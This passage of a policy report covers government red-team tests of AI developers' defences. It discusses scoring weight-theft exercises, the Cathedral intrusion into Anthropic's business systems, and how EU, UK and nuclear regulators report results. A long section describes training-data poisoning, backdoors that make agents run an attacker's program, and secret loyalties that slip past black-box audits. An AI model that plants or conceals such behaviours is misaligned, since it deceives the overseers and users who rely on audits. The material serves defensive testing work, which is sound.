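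NIST reported that the most capable US models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps, or 89%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that even the strongest completed all 32 in only six or seven runs out of ten. If the last step were the removal of a model's weights, this completion rate would matter more to a government than the average number of steps.

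A low average is also hard to interpret. AISI points out that its step counts don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. Similarly, if a human red team stopped at the third stage of weight theft, the barrier there might be strong, or the team might have lacked a specialist.

It might also have run out of time. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that many models did substantially better, including on hacking tasks, when they could process more text before having to stop. The paper recommends reporting performance across a range of budgets instead of one fixed limit. On The Last Ones, the limit was 100 million tokens, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to do better with more. For a human red team, the equivalent would be to publish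 the stage it had reached by the end of each week and the number of people and hours it had used. If the team was still advancing in the last week, its final score depends on the deadline as much as on the defences.

Another AISI range, "Cooling Tower", shows how an early obstacle can leave later stages untested. It focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete the range because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show weakness in attacking industrial systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version later completed Cooling Tower in three of ten runs and The Last Ones in six.

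The two ranges are also poor models of a defended company. The attacker starts with access, so the entry stage isn't tested. No defenders respond, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND report by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), concludes that assessments now probably need active defenders, but that such tests cost much more and depend on how skilled those defenders are. That dependence is an advantage when testing a developer, because the skill of its staff is part of what the government wants to know.

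AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards against hacking turned off, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

The models found routes that AISI hadn't intentionally created, which shows the risk of basing a score on a fixed list of steps. The builders of a test range know the steps of any route they planted, but a real developer's network has no planted route, so a long list of expected steps may describe an attack that never happens. The five broad stages are less precise, but they should still apply when the red team finds an unexpected way in.

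### The Cathedral intrusion

An intrusion in October 2026 shows how hard these scores can be to apply. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral carried out the test under a programme that lets outside researchers look for flaws and report them. The attack was therefore authorised, but it was not a government test and had no pass mark.

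The agents got in through third-party software that Anthropic used for sales, staff records and IT. Cathedral's draft report says they reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, including some about Anthropic's advanced models. It also says Cathedral kept its data access to a minimum.

Anthropic confirmed that the agents had reached a limited set of systems, but said they never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the implications for national security and of not disclosing all its testing. Anthropic also said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to the business software (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

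The two accounts of the time may both be true. The successful route could have taken twelve hours, after days of failed attempts. A referee would have recorded both periods. Anthropic's account of its response is also incomplete. Anthropic said that its monitoring flagged "some of" the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day, but not how much activity the monitoring missed or how long the agents had been inside before the first alarm.

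The three methods give these scores:

| Method | Score | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Stages completed | 1 or 2 out of 5 | Whether reaching several business systems counts as wider access |
| Weighted milestones, using the points above | 1 or 4 out of 100 | The same question, and the invented difficulty ratings |
| Chance of getting through each stage | Entry: at least one success; last three stages: no figure | How many routes Cathedral tried, and whether it tried to reach the weights |

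The first two scores look good for Anthropic, but the third better reflects how little the intrusion revealed. It is unclear whether the agents ever tried to reach the weights, and a team that was deliberately limiting its access had reason not to. The lack of a theft is therefore very weak evidence about the defences around the weights. The same stage count would be much stronger evidence if Cathedral had tried for a week to reach the weights and failed.

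Even the score for entry is debatable. If nothing connects the sales and staff software to the weights, the agents hadn't begun a weight theft at all. But internal messages might contain a password or show which engineers have access to the weights. A government would have to decide beforehand whether suppliers' software counts as part of the developer's systems. It probably should if the software holds the developer's credentials or internal messages, since a thief could use them no matter who owned the software.

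The dispute over undisclosed testing matters for the third method because one success in one attempt suggests a much weaker defence than one success after 50 failures. A government red team should therefore log every route it tries, including those that fail, and give the full log to the referees.

An unnamed Trump administration official told the *Washington Post* that if a new startup could do this, "the Chinese aren't far behind". That is a reasonable worry about business systems, but someone would have to test the remaining stages before extending it to model weights.

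### Does a lower score mean a safer developer?

Counting the stages that attackers complete can rank two developers in the wrong order. Suppose a test has five stages. At Developer A, the red team always completes the first four, but a strict limit on outgoing data stops 95% of its attempts to remove the weights. At Developer B, the red team completes only the first stage, breaking in during the last week, and the test ends before it can try the rest. The count makes Developer B look more secure. But an attack on Developer A has about a 5% chance of success, while the chance for Developer B could be anything from 0% to 100%.

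Partial testing helps but may not show which developer's weights are more likely to be stolen. If attackers in further attempts got from entry to wider access at Developer B only 20% of the time, the chance of theft there would be at most 20%, which could still be higher or lower than at Developer A.

Counting stages gives the same credit for a barrier that held and for one that nobody attacked, which is a strong objection to using the count as a pass mark. By contrast, when the NRC's inspectors used to label a partial loss "marginal", they at least knew that the attackers had been trying to destroy the rest of the target set.

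Despite this objection, Developer A is still at risk, because its defences let an intruder come within one barrier of the weights, and a real thief could stay there and keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed is about 40%. At Developer B, an intruder may still have several barriers to defeat, and each one gives the staff another chance to notice the intrusion.

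The government can get most of the benefit of stage scores without adding them up. For each stage, the referees would record one of four results: the defence held, the red team got through, the red team got through after a leg-up, or the stage wasn't tested. Developer A's record would then show one strong barrier behind four weak ones, and Developer B's would show four untested stages, which call for another test. Starting the red team on Developer B's weight server for a few days as a leg-up would probably reveal more about the risk of theft than another month at the login page.

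## Tampering with weights or training as a failure condition

An intruder who reaches a developer's weight server may want to alter the weights rather than copy them. In a hypothetical test, a red team uses a release engineer's login to replace a model awaiting release with an altered version. The developer passes under a volume rule because no weight data leaves the network, even though a real attacker could have changed how the model behaves for millions of people. A stage score wouldn't count the replacement either, because the stages of weight theft don't include writing to the file.

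*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes two aims an attacker might have. Sabotage makes a model worse, for example less capable or more expensive to run. Subversion makes it serve the attacker, often through a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary performance tests tend to reveal sabotage, but they can miss a backdoor because the model can behave normally without the trigger.

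### Where an attacker can make the change

| What the attacker changes | Example | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Swapping the finished model for a retrained one | Write access to the stored weights |
| Training data | Adding documents that teach the model a backdoor | None for public web pages; usually an insider's access for private data |
| Training or evaluation code | Weakening the filter that removes harmful documents, or making a safety test always report a pass | Write access to the code |
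| Serving software | Adding a hidden instruction to every customer's request | Write access to the servers or their settings |

Banerjee and Aarne consider training data the main route for tampering. Crude damage to the weights, such as random noise, is easier to catch because developers save copies of a model throughout training and record each copy's error, so a sudden jump stands out. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker swapping in a different model.

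An attacker can poison public data without breaking in. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. A test that checks only for intruders on the developer's network would miss an attack like this.

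### How small a change can be

The best-known evidence is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. In the main comparison, larger models also got proportionally more clean text, so the poisoned documents made up a smaller share of their training data.

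That smaller share made little difference. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, and a rise of 50 already means noticeably worse text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents were about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. The researchers also found that in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

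Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, though, and Anthropic noted that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether backdoors survive post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into a product.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the training data for models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's program. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model did this at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, it did so on 10.5%. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor. After the first stage of training, the largest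 poisoned models averaged 58.5% on these tests and the clean one 58.3%.

With only 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the rate fell to 1.4% in a single training run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. Producing harmful actions may therefore take much more poisoned data than producing gibberish, although the two studies measured success differently.

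It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that attacks worked better as models grew. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a milder behaviour, a preference for one company over its rival. After instruction tuning, a form of post-training, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that sensitivity to poison depends on how far training has progressed as well as on model size. All these models are tiny compared with frontier models, so neither trend reliably predicts what would happen at that scale.

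Developers filter their training data, but a filter has to be extremely accurate to stop an attack that needs so few documents:

documents to plant = documents needed ÷ (1 − share the filter catches)

If 250 documents are enough and the filter catches 99.9% of planted documents, the attacker has to plant 250,000 for 250 to get through. Banerjee and Aarne do the same calculation in tokens for a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters and find that the planted text would still be only 0.00029% of the training data. Their calculation assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model almost 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained.

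A volume threshold makes little sense for tampering, because an attacker who changes a millionth of a model's training data might control part of what the model does, whereas stealing 1% of its weights may yield nothing useful.

### Proposals to test for planted behaviour

Banerjee and Aarne propose a US government programme with two kinds of exercise. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into the systems that hold training data and train models. Specialist companies would start with that access and try to plant hidden behaviours, using test copies of the models and training systems to avoid ruining a real training run. In the first rounds, the attackers would have full access and know the defences. Later rounds would remove those advantages to find out how much defence is enough to stop the attackers.

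They are unsure how to test the poisoning of pretraining data, the huge collection of text a model learns from first. The planted behaviour would have to survive every later stage of training. If it did, the developer might have to start again at enormous cost.

Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* proposes a $250 million pilot that would include this kind of attack. A red team would put harmless but detectable poison in sources of training data, and a blue team would try to stop it. The red team would start on day 60 and demonstrate the results on released models by day 180. This schedule is ambitious, because a developer would have to collect the planted text, train on it and release the model within four months. If nothing showed up by day 180, the referees would have to call the result indeterminate, because the filters might have worked or developers might not have used the text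 yet. Poison on public websites could also end up in the models of developers that never agreed to the test.

Auditors could easily miss a planted behaviour if a government instead asked them to examine the finished model for anything suspicious. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only in conversations with users who already held extreme views. A fixed set of questioning methods exposed the behaviour only when the auditors knew which politician it favoured, and even then the best method succeeded in only 17% of attempts. Checking the training data worked better, though it became less precise as the share of poisoned data fell.

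Auditors who can inspect the weights may do better. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compared models' weights with those of clean models and flagged every backdoored model in its tests. The method also wrongly flagged two of six clean models trained with a different setting, but a correction removed the false alarms. A developer with a new kind of model might have no clean models to compare it with.

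Referees can avoid much of this difficulty by using the red team's records. If the team plants a known marker, the referees can look for it directly.

### What should count as a failure

A marker is a harmless change that the referees can recognise. In a weights file, it could be a few altered values in a stand-in model that goes through the normal release process. In training or serving code, it could be a line that writes a random number to a log. In training data, it could be documents about an invented village, which the red team adds and later tests by asking the model to name the village's mayor.

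Testers would first need to try out the village by training a small model on the same documents without any filtering. If that model didn't learn the mayor's name, the name's absence from the real model wouldn't show whether the developer's defences had worked.

With markers, the government can test four conditions. The suggested results are inferences from the evidence above and from the rules for theft.

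| Condition | Suggested result |
|---|---|
| The red team can write to the weights, data, code or serving software | Record it; fail only if the team can also alter the checks that would reveal a change |
| The red team places a marker | Record it and start the clock |
| The marker survives to release | Fail |
| Nobody notices the marker within a set time | Fail if the model is already in service |

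Write access alone is too strict a failure condition for tampering, just as access alone is for theft. Many engineers have to change code and data to do their jobs, and good defences also include reviews that catch bad changes after someone makes them.

The exception is an intruder who can alter both the model and the records the developer uses to check it. The two form a target set, because altering both lets the intruder hide a change to the model from those checks. A developer should fail outright if the red team gains this access, even if the team doesn't place a marker.

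Placing a marker proves that the red team's write access works, but the developer can still find the marker before release. If the red team alters a model on 1 March, staff notice on 20 April, and the release is due on 1 May, the seven-week delay shows poor monitoring, but no customer has used the altered model. The developer should fail the test if it approves the release with the marker still in place. The few employees who know about the test can then stop the release at the last moment, and the referees should still count the marker as having survived.

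If a model already in service is altered, staff should have to identify the change and take the model out of service within hours, because customers are using it in the meantime. The government could start with a 24-hour deadline, but there is no evidence yet to justify a particular number.

Markers planted on public websites should have a different rule for now. *AI Forge*, a research agenda from the US defence research agency DARPA, calls guaranteeing the integrity of internet-scale training data "likely intractable". If one planted document getting past the filters meant failure, every developer would probably fail, and the government would not learn which ones had better defences. The government could instead publish the share of planted documents that each developer's filters caught. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a similar internal check, in which developers feed known malicious samples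 to their filters to see whether someone has weakened the filters.

### What hashes and signatures can detect

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. With a standard 256-bit hash, changing a single bit of a two-terabyte weights file produces a completely different code. A digital signature links the hash to a secret key, so anyone can check that the holder of the key approved exactly that file. A provenance record lists the data and code that went into a model and who approved each step.

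These tools are good at revealing changes to something that the developer has already approved. They are much weaker against earlier changes.

| What changes | After signing | Before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | A hash check reveals it | The signature covers the altered weights |
| Training data | A new hash of the stored data reveals it | The record accurately lists the poisoned document |
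| Training or evaluation code | A hash check reveals it | The record shows who made the change, which may help reviewers |
| Serving software | A hash check reveals it, if the signature covers instructions and settings | The signature covers the altered software |

If a developer trains a model on poisoned data and then signs it, every later check will confirm that the file is genuine, even though the model has a backdoor. A talk listed for a 2026 conference of OWASP, a software security organisation, describes an altered adapter (a small add-on file for a model) that passes a byte-for-byte hash comparison and activates only on a hidden trigger phrase.

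The weights change at every step of training, so there is no fixed file to check. Banerjee and Aarne discuss saving a copy and its history at each step, but expect storage to be a major obstacle. For a two-terabyte model trained in 100,000 steps, the copies of the weights alone would take 200 petabytes. If developers could make training exactly repeatable, an auditor could rerun part of it and compare the results, but this needs more research. A rerun also wouldn't expose poisoned data, because it would use the same documents.

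DARPA's agenda calls for several of these tools, along with "diff testing", which compares how two versions of a model behave. Diff testing could reveal a change that a signature misses, but only if the test happens to include the trigger.

Signatures also depend on the people who control the key. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* lists company executives among the people a model might secretly serve, and an executive might be able to order a signature. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve each release and that someone independently check that the model in service is the approved one. A red team could test this by playing one corrupt approver and trying to get a marked model released. The team should also change a model after the servers have loaded it, because checking the stored file wouldn't detect that change.

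### Why late detection is worth more than it is for theft

A developer can't take back stolen weights, but it can replace altered ones. It needs to discover the change and still have a clean copy. RAND recommends regular backups of model weights in secure locations, and for tampering their age matters:

the developer can restore a clean copy if its oldest backup is older than the change

If a developer keeps backups for 30 days and discovers a change 40 days after it was made, every backup may contain it. A test could check whether a clean backup exists by asking the developer to restore the model from before the marker was added and prove that the marker is gone.

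If the training data was poisoned from the start, restoring a file helps only if that copy was saved before the model was trained on the poisoned documents. Graf and colleagues warn that the developer may have to retrain from scratch. That could be expensive, but the damage to the model can be repaired, unlike the damage from a theft.

Harm outside the company may not be reversible. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that secretly adds weaknesses to software for nine months before its developer finds out. Replacing the model wouldn't remove those weaknesses, and its users couldn't easily tell which code was safe. Finding the tampering after a day would be far better than after nine months, so the government should publish the detection time even when the developer has failed the test.

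Banerjee points out that nobody hears about the most successful sabotage operations, so a lack of known incidents shouldn't count as reassurance.

Egress limits don't protect against tampering, because the attacker sends data in. Souly and colleagues poisoned their largest model with 420,000 tokens, which at four bytes per token would take up less than two megabytes, small enough to attach to an email. An egress limit might stop an attacker from copying the model and retraining it elsewhere, but the attacker could still try to retrain it on the developer's computers.

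### One verdict or two

Governments could reasonably test theft and tampering together, because the same stolen login may let an intruder both read and change the weights, and one exercise costs less than two. Banerjee and Aarne want a single security standard to cover both threats, so that developers don't have to follow competing sets of rules.

A single standard can still give separate verdicts on theft and tampering. A developer with a strict egress limit and poor control over its training code might pass on theft and fail on tampering. If the government published only "fail", customers wouldn't know whether to worry about using the model. Letting the pass on theft offset the failure on tampering would also make the verdict misleading.

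The likely attackers differ as well. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, treats theft and sabotage as separate motives for China. Banerjee and Aarne don't consider criminal gangs leading suspects for tampering, because stealing weights or demanding ransoms pays better. A red team that imitates such a gang could therefore be a realistic test for theft but a poor one for tampering. US nuclear rules also treat theft and sabotage as separate threats, although the defences overlap.

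Separate verdicts look better for now, mainly because the tests are at different stages of development. A red team can already try to remove a stand-in file while referees measure how much of it arrives, but nobody has yet shown how to run a realistic test of pretraining poisoning within a few months. With two verdicts, the government could publish a result on theft and changes to stored weights while marking pretraining data as "not tested".

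## Verdicts or findings: what financial and nuclear regulators report

A government could also test an AI developer and list the weaknesses it found without giving a verdict. Financial regulators in the European Union and the United Kingdom do this, and in April 2026 the NRC decided to stop calling its exercises effective or ineffective. Their reasons may not apply to model weights, because a developer can't undo a theft by learning from it.

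### How an EU test ends

Suppose a red team has spent 12 weeks attacking a European bank. It captured four of its five flags, including one in the payment system, and the bank's security staff noticed only one suspicious email. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets binding rules for these tests, including deadlines for the steps that follow.

| Time | Step |
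|---|---|
| When the attack ends | The control team tells the defenders that it was a test |
| Within 4 weeks | The red team submits its report |
| Within 10 weeks | The defenders submit their own report, and both sides replay the attack |
| No fixed deadline | The authority checks that both reports are complete |
| Within 8 weeks of the authority's approval of the reports | The bank submits a summary and a remediation plan |
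| After the authority approves the summary and plan | The authority issues an attestation |

The red team's report covers both the routes that failed and those that worked, and explains the root cause of each successful attack. The defenders, or blue team, then list what they detected at each step of the attack, with log entries as evidence. At this bank, most of that list would be blank, which would show where the monitoring failed.

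In the replay, the two teams go through the attack together and discuss what the red team could have done with more time. They also hold a purple-teaming exercise, in which attackers and defenders work together on questions the test left open. They might try a scenario the red team never reached.

The bank's remediation plan must state each weakness's root cause, a proposed fix, an expected completion date, who is responsible and the risk of leaving the weakness alone. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Remediation Plan Guidance* (2025) recommends that banks deal with causes as well as symptoms. If the red team got in through an unpatched server, the bank should patch that server and improve the process that left it unpatched.

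The guidance lets a bank postpone a fix if the risk is within its "risk appetite" (the amount of risk it is willing to accept) or if the fix would cost far more than it is worth. The bank must justify the decision. This flexibility would be harder to defend for an AI developer. Much of the harm from stolen weights could fall on other people, so the developer's own risk appetite would be a poor guide to how much risk is acceptable.

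None of these documents contains an overall mark. The ECB's framework states that the test "will not result in a 'pass or fail'", and that its purpose is to show strengths and weaknesses so that the firm can improve.

### What the attestation certifies

The attestation is a signed statement that the test followed the rules. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025), it lists the dates, the business functions in scope, any of those functions the red team didn't test, and the documents the authority examined. The template has no space for the number of flags captured, so the bank that lost four of its five flags would get the same wording as a bank that lost none.

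This makes sense because the attestation is meant to help other authorities accept the test instead of demanding their own, and they can learn how the bank performed from the summary and remediation plan. But a customer who heard only that a bank had an official attestation for its cyberattack test could easily mistake it for proof of security. An AI developer might advertise a similar certificate, so a government that issued one should state on it that the certificate doesn't assess the developer's defences.

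The EU system therefore has something like a pass mark, but it applies to how the firm conducts the test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, which covers the large banks it supervises directly, allows the ECB to refuse an attestation or require a new test if a bank breaks the rules. One possible reason is that the defenders found out about the test in advance. An attestation can also lead to disputes, and the attestation guidance tells authorities to check whether firms can appeal against it under national law.

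The follow-up depends on the authority. The ECB's framework says supervisors "might" follow up on the results, but should remember that the tests are "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments". For the large banks, a supervisory team assesses the results and the remediation plan. The ECB describes the test as both a learning experience and "an effective supervisory tool".

These aims can conflict, because bank staff may be less frank if their supervisor will read what they write. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let the officials who oversee a test supervise the same bank during the test, unless the authority is short of staff or expertise. This separation may help the test run well, but it doesn't keep the results from the bank's supervisors, because the Commission wants the test officials to work closely with them afterwards so that the supervisors understand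 the findings.

### CBEST in the United Kingdom

The UK's financial regulators have run a similar programme, CBEST, since 2014. They choose which firms to test as part of their normal supervision and can request a test after a security incident, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* says that CBEST "is not a pass/fail test", but the regulators use the results to form a view of the firm's security.

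After the attack, the testers show the regulator how far they got in each scenario and say what they think they could have done with more time and resources. They also assess how well the firm detects and responds to attacks, and the firm can't vet that assessment before the regulator gets it. The firm and the regulator then agree on a remediation plan, and the regulator tracks the work for six to twelve months or longer. The firm has to officially confirm that each fix is complete.

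The guide also tells testers to inform the regulator if they suspect that a firm has left vulnerable systems out of scope, warned its security staff, altered the final reports or pressed for a favourable result. Firms evidently have reasons to manipulate a test even when they cannot formally fail it, probably because they still care what their regulator thinks of them.

The latest published results come from 13 assessments in the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025). It groups the weaknesses into five areas:

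- infrastructure and data security, including unpatched systems and poor encryption of stored data;
- identity and access, including weak passwords and accounts with too many permissions;
- detection and response, including poorly tuned alarms and trouble detecting data exfiltration;
- network security, including too little separation between critical systems and the rest;
- staff awareness, including passwords in spreadsheets and helpdesks that didn't check who was calling.

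Banks' trouble detecting exfiltration is the finding most relevant to model weights. It suggests that a government should expect to find the same weakness at some AI developers, although a bank's confidential records may be much smaller than a weights file and so easier to hide in ordinary traffic.

The Bank also counted 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per assessment. A tactic can be as modest as finding employees' names online, so the figure doesn't show how many of the 13 firms lost control of a critical system. A member of parliament would learn a lot about common weaknesses from these findings, but not whether the country's banks could stop a serious attack.

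Outsiders also can't tell whether firms are learning from the tests, because the published themes don't name the firms. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023) said that its findings "again" showed the importance of basic security practices, and the 2025 edition still describes some of the gaps as foundational. This repetition could mean that the same firms keep making the same mistakes and the follow-up isn't working well, or only that the problems are common among the different firms tested each year.

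The Bank warns firms not to treat a finding as closed until they have checked that the fix works and reduces the risk. It strongly encourages them to use a different testing company for each test, and the regulators ask questions when a firm doesn't. Changing testers would also help AI developers, since a new red team may try routes that the last one overlooked.

### The NRC drops its labels

While financial regulators have avoided verdicts, the NRC has been moving away from them. It used four labels for its exercises in 2025, cut them to three in January 2026, and now plans to use none. In February, the NRC's staff proposed dropping "effective" and "ineffective" because the words had fostered a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. The staff also argued that simulations and time-outs can distort an exercise, so guards who lose one might not lose a real fight.

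Under the existing rules, a plant that lost received only a finding of very low significance. Under the proposal, a loss alone would no longer lead to a finding. The plant would enter the weaknesses into its own system for correcting problems, and NRC inspectors would check some of the corrections during routine inspections. They could still issue findings for other deficiencies.

The NRC commissioners agreed on 2 April and wrote in their decision that exercise outcomes should "be about learning and correcting any weaknesses". Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the change in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), saying that without labels, both sides would think more about what they could gain from an exercise and less about who won. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about how people will behave.

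The staff paper lists six possible drawbacks of the wider overhaul, which also gives plants a larger role in writing scenarios and reduces routine inspections:

- the quality of scenarios written by plants could vary, and plants and the NRC could disagree about them;
- people might think that the NRC's oversight had become less direct;
- people might think that plants were less accountable for correcting weaknesses, because losing an exercise would no longer lead to a violation;
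- inspectors might miss breaches of the rules in lower-risk areas;
- some areas might not get inspections at regular intervals;
- the NRC might find cybersecurity problems later if plants didn't report them.

Only the point about accountability directly concerns the labels. The staff described it as a matter of perception, but dropping the labels also has a practical effect, because a formal finding gives the regulator a record and some leverage. The first drawback conflicts with one of the staff's own aims, since they wanted to drop the labels partly to end disputes over scenarios but expected another part of the same package to create new disputes.

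Industry representatives supported the change, saying it "emphasizes improvements to protective strategies rather than 'pass/fail' outcomes". They also backed a plan to score scenarios by difficulty and cap the score. The industry itself is developing the scoring method, which would limit how many of the official attacker's capabilities a scenario could include. The NRC staff said scenarios would remain challenging, but acknowledged that people might think the exercises no longer tested the full threat.

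Dropping the verdicts may reduce the pressure from plants for easier tests without ending it. The industry will still have other reasons to want a cap, including cost and realism.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, attacked the overhaul in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026). Edwin Lyman, its director of nuclear power safety, objected mainly to the plan for plants to run their own exercises after 2028 while the NRC watches. He called this "a stage-managed event—akin to a professional wrestling match" and argued that it creates an unacceptable potential for conflicts of interest. Groom answered that the NRC would never give up all control and would still choose the targets. Lyman returned to the subject in September in the essay *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026).

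Lyman's criticism is about who runs the test rather than what the NRC calls the result, but each change makes the other more worrying. A plant that runs its own exercise has an interest in describing it favorably, and a clear rule for what counts as losing would make that harder. The lack of a verdict matters less if an independent team ran the attack and reported what happened.

As a safeguard, the commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if plants' performance declines significantly. But according to the staff paper, the annual report to Congress will need a new format because the NRC will no longer make formal decisions about outcomes. Until now, anyone could count how many exercises the guards had lost each year. The NRC will need another way to recognise a decline, and the public may be unable to recognise one.

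### The case for verdicts and the case for findings

The main advantage of a verdict is that it can trigger a response automatically. Under the NRC's three-outcome procedure, a plant that loses an exercise must face another one, without anyone first having to decide whether the loss was serious enough. A verdict also makes a bad result harder to hide and gives executives a simple reason to spend money on security before the test.

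But the force of a verdict depends on its consequences. The NRC's label "ineffective" sounded much worse than the minor finding that came with it. A bank that receives no verdict but has a determined supervisor may be under more pressure to improve than a plant that officially fails with only a minor finding.

Verdicts also give firms a reason to dispute the test. A firm can object beforehand that the scenario is unrealistic and blame the referees afterwards. Regulators who want to avoid these disputes may gradually accept easier scenarios. Firms may also spend money on the defences that the test measures and neglect the others.

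A verdict may also discourage firms from helping the red team. A bank has little to lose by giving a stuck red team a leg-up if a captured flag is only a finding. But if it meant a fail, the control team would have good reason to refuse, and nobody would learn whether the later defences worked. A government could avoid this by recording results after such help separately, but the firm would have to trust it to do so.

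Reporting findings instead of a verdict should also make it easier for defenders to admit what they missed. In the EU process, defenders must document much of the evidence of their own failures, and a security manager whose job depended on the verdict might write a less useful report. The argument is persuasive, but neither the ECB nor the NRC offers a comparison showing that firms become more secure when regulators drop verdicts.

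When a test produces findings rather than a verdict, a catastrophic failure can end up as one item among many. In a hypothetical test of an AI developer, a red team copies 300 gigabytes of readable weights, three times the agreed threshold, through a backup system. The report lists this as the first of 23 findings. The developer already plans to replace the backup system next year, so the remediation plan uses that completion date. Everyone has followed the process, but the weights could remain easy to steal for a year.

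A plain "fail" would make that outcome much harder to accept. But the developer would learn nothing from that verdict alone about the other 22 weaknesses, some of which a different attacker might use.

### Why model weights are a different case

Regulators' reasons for avoiding verdicts are weaker for model weights, partly because of how often each side wins in existing tests. A verdict is most informative when either result is realistically possible. US nuclear guards win most exercises, so the label "effective" adds little to what people already expect. CBEST red teams succeed with dozens of tactics per firm, so nearly every bank might fail under a strict verdict. Nobody knows yet how often AI developers would stop a capable red team, and the first few tests would be valuable partly because they would show this.

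The NRC has also run these exercises since 1991, according to Nuclear News, and has had time to learn which labels are useful. A regulator with decades of results can reasonably decide that it no longer needs a simple score, but a government with no results can't use that argument.

The time allowed for repairs matters even more. Suppose a red team removes a stand-in for the weights in the fourth week of a 12-week test. If everyone used the full time allowed under the EU rules, the remediation plan would arrive 26 weeks later: eight weeks for the rest of the attack, ten for the reports and replay, and eight for the plan. The authority's own checks would add to that. Judging by the UK's experience, the repairs could then take another six to twelve months, so a real thief might be able to use the same route for over a year.

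The ECB's framework lets the control team start fixing a critical weakness during the test, after consulting the official who oversees it. Leaving this to judgement is reasonable for a bank, because an early repair might reveal the test and the bank can often recover from an attack. For model weights, the government should require an early repair whenever the red team shows that it can remove them, even if the rest of the exercise is lost, because the theft would be irreversible.

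It may also make sense to start gently. A US programme would probably be voluntary at first, since the June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security refers to partnerships with willing companies, and a developer that expected a public failure could decline to take part. EU financial regulation offers a partial precedent. The ECB published its framework in 2018, but tests became compulsory for the most important firms only when the new EU law began to apply in January 2025, and that law still didn't introduce a verdict on the firm's security.

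### Findings with a few compulsory responses

A government could use both systems, reporting most weaknesses as findings but naming in advance a few outcomes that always require action. An obvious one would be the red team removing more readable weight data than the threshold allows. Another might be an altered model reaching customers.

The government would then produce three documents, each with its own purpose.

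| Document | What it establishes | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Whether the test followed the rules | Other agencies and governments |
| Statement of compulsory outcomes | Whether any of the named outcomes occurred, and whether the developer has completed the required response | Senior officials; the public, after a delay |
| Findings and remediation plan | How the attacks worked, what stopped them and what needs fixing | The developer and the officials who follow up |

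In the backup system example, the statement would record that the red team had crossed the threshold. The developer would have to close that route or move the weights elsewhere within days, and a red team would then repeat the attack. The other 22 findings would go into an ordinary plan with dates and owners, and the developer could postpone some of those fixes if it had a good reason.

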